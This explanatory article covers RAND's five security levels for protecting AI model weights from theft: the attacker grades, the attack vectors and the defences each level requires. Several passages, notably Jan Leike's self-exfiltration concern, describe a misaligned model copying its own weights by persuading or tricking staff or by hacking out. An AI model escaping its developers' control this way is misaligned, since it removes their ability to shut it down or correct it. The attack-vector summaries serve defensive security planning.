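# How RAND's security levels for AI model weights turned safety concerns into security standards

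## Why AI developers feared losing their models (up to 2023)

The RAND security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe how well an artificial intelligence (AI) developer protects its models against theft. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, published them in May 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined each level by the attackers that the protection should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. AI companies have since written the levels into their safety policies, and governments and legislators have drawn on them. By the time the levels appeared, developers and safety researchers had been arguing for at least two years about what would happen if someone stole an advanced model, and they feared quite different things.

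### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works by multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Some of these come from the user's text, and most of the rest are the model's weights. The developer's computers set the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Practically everything the model can do is stored in the weights, and they are portable. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, points out that they amount to a single computer file somewhere in the developer's lab.

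Making that file costs far more than using it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than ten trillion words of output. A thief would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

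RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. Many employees need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model (one at least as capable as the best models existing when it is developed) can fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, so copying them is easier to notice and prevent.

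Theft differs from ordinary misuse because of where the model runs. Most leading developers keep the weights and sell access to a model running on their own servers, so they can watch for abuse, close accounts, retrain the model to refuse certain requests, or switch it off. Users do find ways around these controls, but the developer can respond. A thief who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where nobody is watching. They can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, made both points in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

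### The LLaMA leak

The best-known loss of weights before 2024 followed a limited release, not a break-in. In February 2023 Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced LLaMA, four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a "race to the bottom" from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion.

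In a June 2023 letter, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley pressed Meta on the difference between a model that a company hosts and one that anyone can download. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender poses as someone's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators argued that a company can update a hosted model when people abuse it, but that bad actors would always have LLaMA.

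The leak is weaker evidence about theft than its fame suggests. Meta had already sent the weights to outsiders, and by the senators' own account it had done little to make the model refuse anything, so there were few safeguards to strip. After three months, the senators could point to only modest misuse, such as automated conversation on the dating app Tinder. The leak did show how fast weights spread and that nobody can call them back. That July, Meta deliberately published the weights of its next model, Llama 2. Some people thought the alarm was misplaced altogether. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objecting to policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium".

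### What developers and researchers feared

Much of the writing from 2023 focused on criminals and terrorists. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that far more people can afford to misuse an advanced model than can afford to build one. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. It acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but called it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

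Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, according to a partial transcript of the hearing. His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, which he said ran from the chips to the finished models (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

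The loss of safeguards makes this first worry worse. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a thief can take a model before its release, when the developer may not have finished testing it or training it to refuse harmful requests. Dangerous capabilities can also appear late and without warning, so a company might not learn how much protection a model needed until after it was stolen.

Other writers worried more about rival states. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) addressed readers concerned about human extinction. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They expected state hackers to target companies working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. States might want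 military tools or commercial secrets. Above all, they might come to believe that AGI was strategically decisive. Ladish and Heim stressed that this belief would be enough to prompt an attack, even if it was false.

Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, also warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

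Protecting an AI project from ordinary cybercriminals is "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult", in Ladish and Heim's judgement, while protecting it from a state is extremely difficult. The paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, listed 31 authors. Each would have had a laptop and some access to the model, and the project would also have used cloud services and software written by outsiders. Attackers could exploit a flaw in any of these or trick a person. Ladish and Heim cite both Pegasus, spyware that cost states millions of dollars and could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything, and the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts, probably the work of teenagers who had manipulated a few employees.

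How quickly a stolen model loses value also depends on what the thief wants it for. In the 2024 interview, Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a theft still matters much once better models arrive. Nevo answered that it matters less for competition between countries, though a theft might still give a state years of advantage. He said he worried most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, a danger that remains even when better models exist.

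Another fear was that the risk of theft would change how developers themselves behaved. Ladish and Heim argued that good security would reduce the competitive pressure on AGI developers and make it harder for incautious groups to obtain the technology by hacking a careful one. A later post on the blog AI Lab Watch explains this pressure with the case of a company whose AI greatly speeds up AI research. If a rival can steal that AI at once, the company has no lead and cannot pause for safety work without being overtaken.

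Better security might also encourage racing. Winning is worth less if the runner-up can always steal the winner's model, so protecting the model gives companies more reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* presents this as a plausible side effect without calling it likely. Both effects could be real. A secure lead helps safety only if the company holding it slows down, and securing the weights cannot guarantee that.

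The last worry was that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might copy its own weights to a server they don't control, without any outside thief. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called this self-exfiltration and described it in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. His rule of thumb was that developers control a model if it runs on their servers, because they can shut it down once they notice harm. They probably can't do so after it escapes, and finding every copy is close to hopeless.

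Leike saw at least three ways a model could escape: persuading an employee to copy the weights, tricking an employee into it, or breaking through the company's software defences. A human attacker would use much the same routes, so some defences work against both. For instance, giving fewer employees direct access to the weights leaves fewer people for the model to persuade or trick. But Leike insisted that the threat was different, since the world had never seen a digital system hack its way out. It also raises the question of whether the model would try to escape, which doesn't arise with an ordinary stolen file.

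The evidence was thin. Leike wrote that the best models were still "pretty bad" at the dangerous tasks researchers were starting to measure. He guessed that an escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones and might end up paying its computing bills through crime. Ladish and Heim had touched on the danger of escape a year earlier. In their view, anyone who thought a Docker container (a common way of isolating a program) was enough to contain a code-writing model of uncertain abilities had not understood the problem.

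### Promises without a measure

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third commitment in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covered the unreleased weights of models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies promised to treat these weights as core intellectual property, keep them in an "appropriately secure environment", limit access to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning harm by someone with legitimate access. The document gives no criteria for what counts as appropriately secure. Eight more companies made voluntary commitments in September.

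The same document mentions self-replication as part of safety testing, not security. Companies were to check whether new models could copy themselves, while the promise about weights dealt with cyberattacks and insiders. Leike's worry and the worry about thieves were therefore in different parts of the agreement, and different teams may have handled them.

Four days after the announcement, on the day Amodei testified, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) gave more detail. Anthropic wanted frontier models protected far beyond normal commercial practice, and asked governments to treat advanced AI much like critical infrastructure, a category that includes financial services. Its main proposal was two-party control, in which no employee has standing access to the most sensitive systems. Anyone who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and receives it for a limited time.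 Anthropic also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, and suggested that the US government could require such practices from AI companies seeking government contracts.

Anthropic acknowledged that it was still putting these concrete measures in place. It said that large technology companies already used two-party control against the most advanced attackers. It did not estimate which attackers the measures together would keep out of an AI company, or how much longer they would do so than a rival's measures.

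That omission became more awkward once companies began to publish safety frameworks, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if testing shows that a model can do a certain harmful thing. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

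A policy of this kind has to specify how much security is enough for a given danger, and a list of measures isn't sufficient for that. Two companies may both require a colleague's approval for access to the weights, while one of them runs its models on machines that an outsider could break into with modest effort. A company also can't publish everything about its defences, because some details would help an attacker.

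RAND then took up the problem. It accepted that each company must plan its own security, but warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. It argued that safety frameworks would work only if companies and outsiders had a "shared understanding" of how security measures translate into actual security. At the end of 2023 no such understanding existed, so an official comparing two companies' promises had no common scale for judging which company a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would find harder to steal from.

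## How RAND ranked attackers and ways to steal a model (2023 to May 2024)

RAND created a common scale by ranking attackers first and then working out the defences needed against them. It published an interim report in 2023 and the full study in 2024. Much of the evidence came from interviews with security and AI experts, because the most capable attackers rarely leave a public record.

### Who made the study and who paid for it

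Five of the six people who wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) worked at RAND. They included Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from the security firm Pattern Labs, now Irregular. Irregular's page about the study, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, names him as the firm's chief executive.

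RAND credits the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them, but it had well-documented ties to donors who worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had discretion over the money and divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies, and a research fund on emerging technology and security. An earlier gift of $5.5 million had launched the training programme and the research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that gift partly by praising Matheny's past work on technology and security, including in the White House. Matheny also co-wrote the interim report on model weights.

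The grant descriptions show that donors concerned about AI supported RAND's work on technology and security, but none mentions the weights study, so they don't show that these donors paid for it. Such donors still give to RAND. For the 2025 fiscal year, RAND's *How We're Funded* lists support from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, and money that Coefficient Giving recommended. About a fifth of RAND's revenue that year came from contributions and foundations, and most of the rest came from US government agencies.

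The acknowledgments RAND added to the study in June 2024 show how widely the team had consulted. The experts RAND thanks for their insights include two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, and the heads of security at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina. They also include Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director. RAND separately thanks people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, among them Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Lennart Heim, who had warned about state hackers in 2022. RAND cautions that not everyone it consulted supports all its conclusions.

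The team interviewed 32 people, according to the methods chapter of RAND's report, although the report's conclusion gives 31. They were six national security officials who specialised in information security, six security industry experts, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

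More than half of the interviewees therefore worked or had worked for the kind of organisation the security levels would grade. They knew how such companies operate and which measures would slow research, but they also had reasons to prefer requirements their employers could meet. Only six were government security officials, the group most likely to have seen secret state operations from the inside.

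### Five grades of attack

RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. It gave each category a title, such as "amateur attempts", but defined it by the people, time, money and existing resources behind an operation. The last column below shows how many of the study's 38 attack methods are feasible for each category, according to the experts' scores.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Feasible methods |
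|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure or access to the company | 10 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | 15 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | 29 |
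| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies and hackers | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | 37 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, with infrastructure and access built over decades | 38 |

RAND grades each operation, so one organisation's operations can receive different grades. For example, a capable hacking group's untargeted attacks count as OC2, but an attack it concentrates on one company counts as OC3. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. The OC4 estimate fits one of the few public figures, which comes from a Washington Post report, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

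The budgets cover only the operation itself. This matters most for states, which develop tools once and use them many times. Buying or developing a way into a particular web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it. RAND warns that people who judge a system's security by the full cost of an attack will underestimate such opponents.

RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of a company's research team, who has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND still put insiders and syndicates together in OC3 because a company needs to invest about as much to stop either, even though the measures only partly overlap.

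### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND next listed attack vectors, distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. It looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real digital system. When it found none, it still included the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret.

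The table below groups the 38 attack vectors by RAND's nine categories and by the least capable class of attacker for whom Nevo and colleagues rate each one feasible.

| Category | Feasible from OC1 or OC2 | Feasible from OC3 | Feasible from OC4 or OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with an available fix; reported flaws without a full fix; individual zero-days | Zero-days at scale | |
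| Compromising credentials | Tricking people; cracking passwords; exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access | | |
| Undermining access controls | | Encryption or authentication flaws; code flaws; secret material that undermines a protocol | Deliberate backdoors |
| Bypassing the main security system | Configuration mistakes; less secure copies | Less secure ways to log in | |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; compromised machine-learning suppliers; prompts that trigger code | Distillation | Model extraction |
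| Difficult access to data or networks | | Reaching isolated networks; eavesdropping and wiretaps | Side-channel attacks |
| Physical access | Planted portable devices | Direct access to systems; access to devices elsewhere | Evading entry controls; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover (OC5 only) |
| Supply chain | Outside services and equipment; outside code | Vendors with access to information | |
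| Human intelligence | | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; access that company leaders approve | Planting job candidates; leverage over the company |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know about or have not fixed. A side-channel attack infers secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use, heat or sound. Model extraction recovers weights by studying a model's responses. Distillation trains another model on those responses, which copies capabilities without taking the weights. RAND included distillation because the report covered copying and "mimicry" as well as theft.

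The historical cases show why RAND looked well beyond hacking. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a London bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Robbers broke into a Chicago data centre four times in two years. Attackers got into the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system, exposing the financial data of 110 million customers.

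RAND concluded that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee or to someone who finds a forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

### How the experts scored the attacks

The experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. Nevo and colleagues defined a score of 1 as a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 as 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

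The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only ordinary protections, roughly those of SL1. If an attack consisted of defeating a particular defence, such as a hardware lock, they assumed that the company had that defence. An attack counted as successful if it made real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker still needed other methods to take them. The estimates also took into account whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk of being caught.

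RAND collected initial estimates, showed experts draft scores, and then held workshops where experts discussed them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion. It disregarded claims that known cases contradicted, for instance when an expert thought an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

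Opinions were closer on the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, and on ordinary digital attacks. They varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and especially on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. The scores are therefore least certain for state operations, where a mistake could matter most.

RAND thought it might have underestimated states. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public cases would miss these attacks, and presumably some methods no outside expert has heard of.

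States have a bigger advantage over criminal groups in getting zero-days at scale than in finding and using a single one. Finding and using one zero-day scores 4 for OC3 and 5 for OC4, while access to zero-days at scale scores 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. Nevo gave one reason in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He said Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its offensive hackers. A state can therefore collect flaws without having to find each one itself.

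The scores also reflected a single point in time, and RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, password cracking, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

### From a score to a security level

RAND used the scores to assign each defence to a security level. A defence against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that vector. For example, if an attack first becomes feasible at OC3, the defence against it first appears at SL3.

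One of RAND's attack vectors, "bribes and cooperation", covers people who help an attacker for money or out of conviction or resentment. The evidence includes Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America, and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes.

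The experts gave this vector a score of 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. This means they thought a lone hacker would probably fail to recruit a useful employee, while an OC3 attacker would succeed 60 to 80 per cent of the time. RAND therefore placed its insider threat programme, which includes background checks and training staff to report suspicious behaviour, at SL3. It did not include insider attacks among those SL2 should stop, though it called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

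In the interview, Nevo illustrated that risk with a hypothetical company where 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent confident that each would never steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The example shows why RAND wanted to reduce the number of people with access as well as vet them.

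Across all the vectors, the largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, where 14 more attacks become feasible. Another eight become feasible at OC4, and military takeover only at OC5. This may explain why RAND gives different figures for how many vectors only OC4 or OC5 attackers can use. The figure is eight in the main text, nine in the table of scores if military takeover is included, and "about a dozen" in the summary.

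Under this cut-off, an attack with a score of 1 may still succeed up to a fifth of the time. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds. If ten groups independently tried an operation with a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. A company that many people want to steal from may therefore need a higher security level than the typical attacker's grade suggests.

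Besides applying the cut-off, RAND considered how defences work together and whether one would still hold if another failed. It revised the levels after several rounds of expert comment. Because the scores describe attacks on a company with ordinary protections, they don't show how much an insider threat programme would reduce the success of bribery. RAND had to leave that to the experts' general judgement.

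A later RAND team tried to narrow that gap in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect AI research know-how. The team asked experts to rate both the feasibility of attacks and the strength of defences, then compared the two ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This was still expert opinion, but it checked the defences more directly.

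### A different question about danger

By ranking attackers, RAND could ask which ones a company must keep away from its model. People worried about AI had been asking how dangerous a model was, and the answer might involve biological weapons, rival states or a loss of control. A security team can't design a system around a general judgment that a model is dangerous, but it can plan to keep out ten professionals with $1 million and several months to spend.

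RAND's ranking of attackers let safety researchers and security officials discuss threats in the same terms without first agreeing on how AI might cause a catastrophe. A researcher who fears terrorists and an official who fears Chinese espionage can each specify the grade of attacker they want to defend against.

RAND did not decide which models need which level, so someone has to judge how dangerous a model is before using the scale. It wrote that the choice depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere.

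The judgement also does not automatically determine a security level. Suppose tests show that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, which points to SL3. But a state might steal the model and then lose control of it, or a thief might publish the weights, as happened with LLaMA. The company has to choose between guarding only against the people it expects to misuse the model and guarding against everyone through whom those people could get it. The second is much more demanding, and RAND's scale is compatible with both.

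### What RAND left out

RAND limited the study to theft of the weights, which are both valuable and comparatively easy to protect. Nevo described this as a place to start. Security specialists usually distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity and availability. RAND covered the confidentiality of the weights and set aside several other problems:

- integrity, or whether someone has tampered with the model;
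- availability, or whether the model keeps running when people need it;
- the secrecy of source code, architecture and training data;
- misuse by people who have legitimate access to the model;
- planning for what to do after a theft.

It also excluded models that developers have released publicly, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. It did not cover measures that governments could take.

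These exclusions limit what a company can infer from a high security level. A company might protect its weights from foreign intelligence services while a paying customer uses the model to plan a crime. Some SL3 measures do help with other problems. For instance, RAND recommends regularly comparing software with a trusted copy, which can reveal tampering, but it included this check mainly because unexpected changes may mean someone is trying to reach the weights. The five attacker grades also describe operations by people, so they don't cover a model that tries to copy its own weights.

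RAND returned to the question of keeping research ideas secret in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five grades of attacker but proposed a separate set of five security levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They listed 44 attack vectors, including careless remarks by employees and people reading a screen over someone's shoulder. An overheard conversation is unlikely to give away terabytes of weights, but it might reveal a valuable training method. The researchers accepted that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

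### Older scales and the cost of a simple one

Standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories, already graded protection by the attacker. The ISA/IEC 62443 series has four security levels, also abbreviated SL. The lowest protects against casual or accidental violations, and the highest against sophisticated attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. RAND's levels describe attackers more concretely, by number of people, length of time and budget.

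RAND cites ISA/IEC 62443 as a standard that can be specific because it covers a narrow type of system. General frameworks had moved towards flexibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, which many kinds of organisation use, encourages each one to set its own requirements. RAND thought this was reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but it wanted a fixed benchmark for AI companies because their failures could harm everyone else. It acknowledged that a fixed list of requirements can distract a security team from the dangers specific to its own company.

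A single scale hides differences between attackers, who vary in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access. RAND assumed that each grade can do everything the lower grades can. It also scored OC3 by the group member best at each attack. The OC3 attacker in the table therefore has a syndicate's hacking skill and a senior researcher's access, a combination that few real attackers have unless a syndicate recruits an insider. SL3 has to defend against both skilled hacking and insider access, but a company worried mainly about a disgruntled employee may want to put the insider measures first. RAND advises companies to find the closest grade and adjust their defences where their likely attackers differ from it.

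The scale also depends on where a company is based. RAND mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and would try to steal the weights secretly. It warned that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power to conduct domestic cyber or physical operations.

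## What each of the five security levels requires

RAND wrote a benchmark for each security level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum for stopping the matching grade of attacker. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. Nevo put the total at 167 measures in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The measures range from shredding printouts to posting armed guards. They cover training, research, the company's own use of the model, the service it sells to the public, and copies that customers run on their own premises.

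### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

A system at SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) by hobbyists and by hackers who use the same attacks on many targets. The company keeps its weights mostly with an ordinary cloud provider, encrypts them, restricts who can open them and logs who does. Employees need a second proof of identity besides a password, which can be a code sent by text message. The IT team installs software updates within two weeks, or within a month in difficult cases. The security team can be a single person, who looks for flaws at least once a year.

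None of this interferes much with daily work, and modern cloud services provide a good part of it. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

SL2 should stop most professional opportunists (OC2), such as a skilled individual or a capable group not focused on this company. Weights may no longer be stored on laptops and must stay on servers under stronger encryption. The company either prevents stray copies or searches its network for them. Anyone who works with the weights must use a physical security key, and use it again after a minute or so. Staff devices get security updates within seven days. The company sends its employees fake phishing emails, pays outsiders who report flaws, hires an accredited firm to try to break in, and keeps qualified people on call day and night.

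At SL2, staff can't use work devices for personal activities or connect from unprotected Wi-Fi. The whole development team can still access the weights, which helps explain why insiders remain such a risk. RAND's main concern at this level is blind spots, since an attacker who tries many ways in needs only one that the company overlooked.

### SL3: fewer people and narrower access

SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3). The company now has to assume that an attacker may have an employee's password, or be an employee. RAND mainly recommends reducing the attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could try to get in, including through suppliers, even the firm that provides the air conditioners.

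The company moves the weights to a few centrally managed locations, on machines that it doesn't share with other organisations or use for less secure work. Researchers can't make extra copies. If the company needs a full copy, for instance to open a new data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive.

Even people with permission to use the weights lose the ability to read the file directly. They work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three designs:

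- **Approved functions.** The security team reviews a fixed set of operations, such as sending the model text and receiving its answer. The review has to be thorough, because a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless but lets a patient user collect the whole file.
- **Any code, little output.** Researchers can run whatever program they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much information comes back. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year.
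- **An isolated room.** Researchers can work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

Limiting output changes how researchers work. In Nevo's example, a researcher who wants a chart normally receives a picture, which uses a lot of data. Under a tight limit, the server would send only the numbers, and the researcher's own computer would draw the chart. Nevo thought a limit of about 100 bits per second could work, since people can't take in information much faster than that, but companies would have to build new tools first.

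Some popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of the three designs without changes. SL3 also slows people down by requiring at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and a security review before sensitive actions. Every employee must undergo a background check, and those with access to the weights must also undergo extensive screening every six months. The security team must have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger.

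One of the sharpest disputes among the experts was over how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND set different caps for different kinds of access: 100 people for running their own code with limited output, 50 for the isolated room, and 20 for making copies. These caps were demanding in 2024, when Nevo said that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. The interfaces make the dispute less serious, because a researcher who can experiment on a model without reading its weights is much less dangerous than one who can copy the file.

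SL3 also introduces independent security layers. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold after every other defence had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, the company treats the whole system as having failed. RAND requires two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers have more zero-days and more methods nobody has seen.

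Each independent layer of defence reduces an attacker's chance of getting through. If an attacker had an even chance of defeating each layer, two layers would leave a one-in-four chance of success, four would leave one in 16, and eight one in 256. Real layers are rarely that independent, though. Two defences can fail together if they run on the same operating system or if one administrator controls both.

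### SL4: replacing trust in software with hardware

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4). At the most critical points, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. The weights stay in a physically separate "protected setup", which can be one machine or a whole data centre. Technicians strip out cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Requests from outside pass through simple, specialised hardware that lets users get answers from the model, or train it further if necessary, but not run arbitrary programs. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements.

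SL4 also calls for confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt data when they send or store it, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker who is already on the machine can steal them then. Confidential computing moves the decryption into a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine.

In RAND's version, the environment generates the encryption key itself and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the model's response. Someone who takes over the rest of the server would find only encrypted weights. In a paper on using this method to run AI models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also call for attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. It lets the company check that nobody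 has replaced the approved code.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. But in mid-2024 the versions for GPUs, the chips that run most large models, did not protect against tampering with the chip itself, and RAND included the measure only "when available".

Daily work becomes much more awkward at this level. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Staff leave their phones outside and do sensitive work on stripped-down computers that run only approved programs. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much outside code. People with direct access to the weights undergo checks comparable to those for US nuclear weapons personnel.

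The company also gives up some commercial freedom by vetting its investors and letting its security team of about 100 people veto product decisions. One of the team's regular tests is to place software inside the protected setup and have it try to copy itself and contact the internet.

### What a limit on output can and cannot stop

At SL3, the limit on output applies only to some ways of using the weights. At SL4, it covers every continuous connection out of the protected setup, and hardware such as a limited-capacity cable enforces it. RAND suggests a yearly allowance of perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size, but says an accurate figure needs more research.

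The table below uses the example of a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, assuming 16 bits per weight and a thief who can use the connection's full bandwidth without interruption.

| Speed limit | All the weights (2 terabytes) | A compressed 4-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | A quarter of the compressed copy (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
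| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days | 14 days |
| 5 per cent of the weights per year (about 3 kilobytes per second) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

A thief could copy the weights overnight at 1 gigabit per second, but at 100 kilobytes per second the security team would have months to notice. Taking a smaller copy would save the thief much of that time. Models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. Many also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which handle any given piece of text, so a thief might find a fraction of the model useful. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It adds that the whole approach may stop working if small models become dangerous in their own right.

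RAND's example for SL3 shows how individual quotas can add up to too large an allowance. In it, each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model, but all 50 accounts together would need only 20 months, and little more than a month to remove a quarter of a 4-bit copy. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, far above the 10 gigabytes allowed by RAND's suggested total limit of 1 per cent of the model's size. A company would therefore have to enforce the total limit as well as the individual quotas.

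Some thefts don't use the limited connection. A thief might carry away the storage drives or find another copy on a less secure machine. Distillation also avoids the limit, because it needs only the model's answers.

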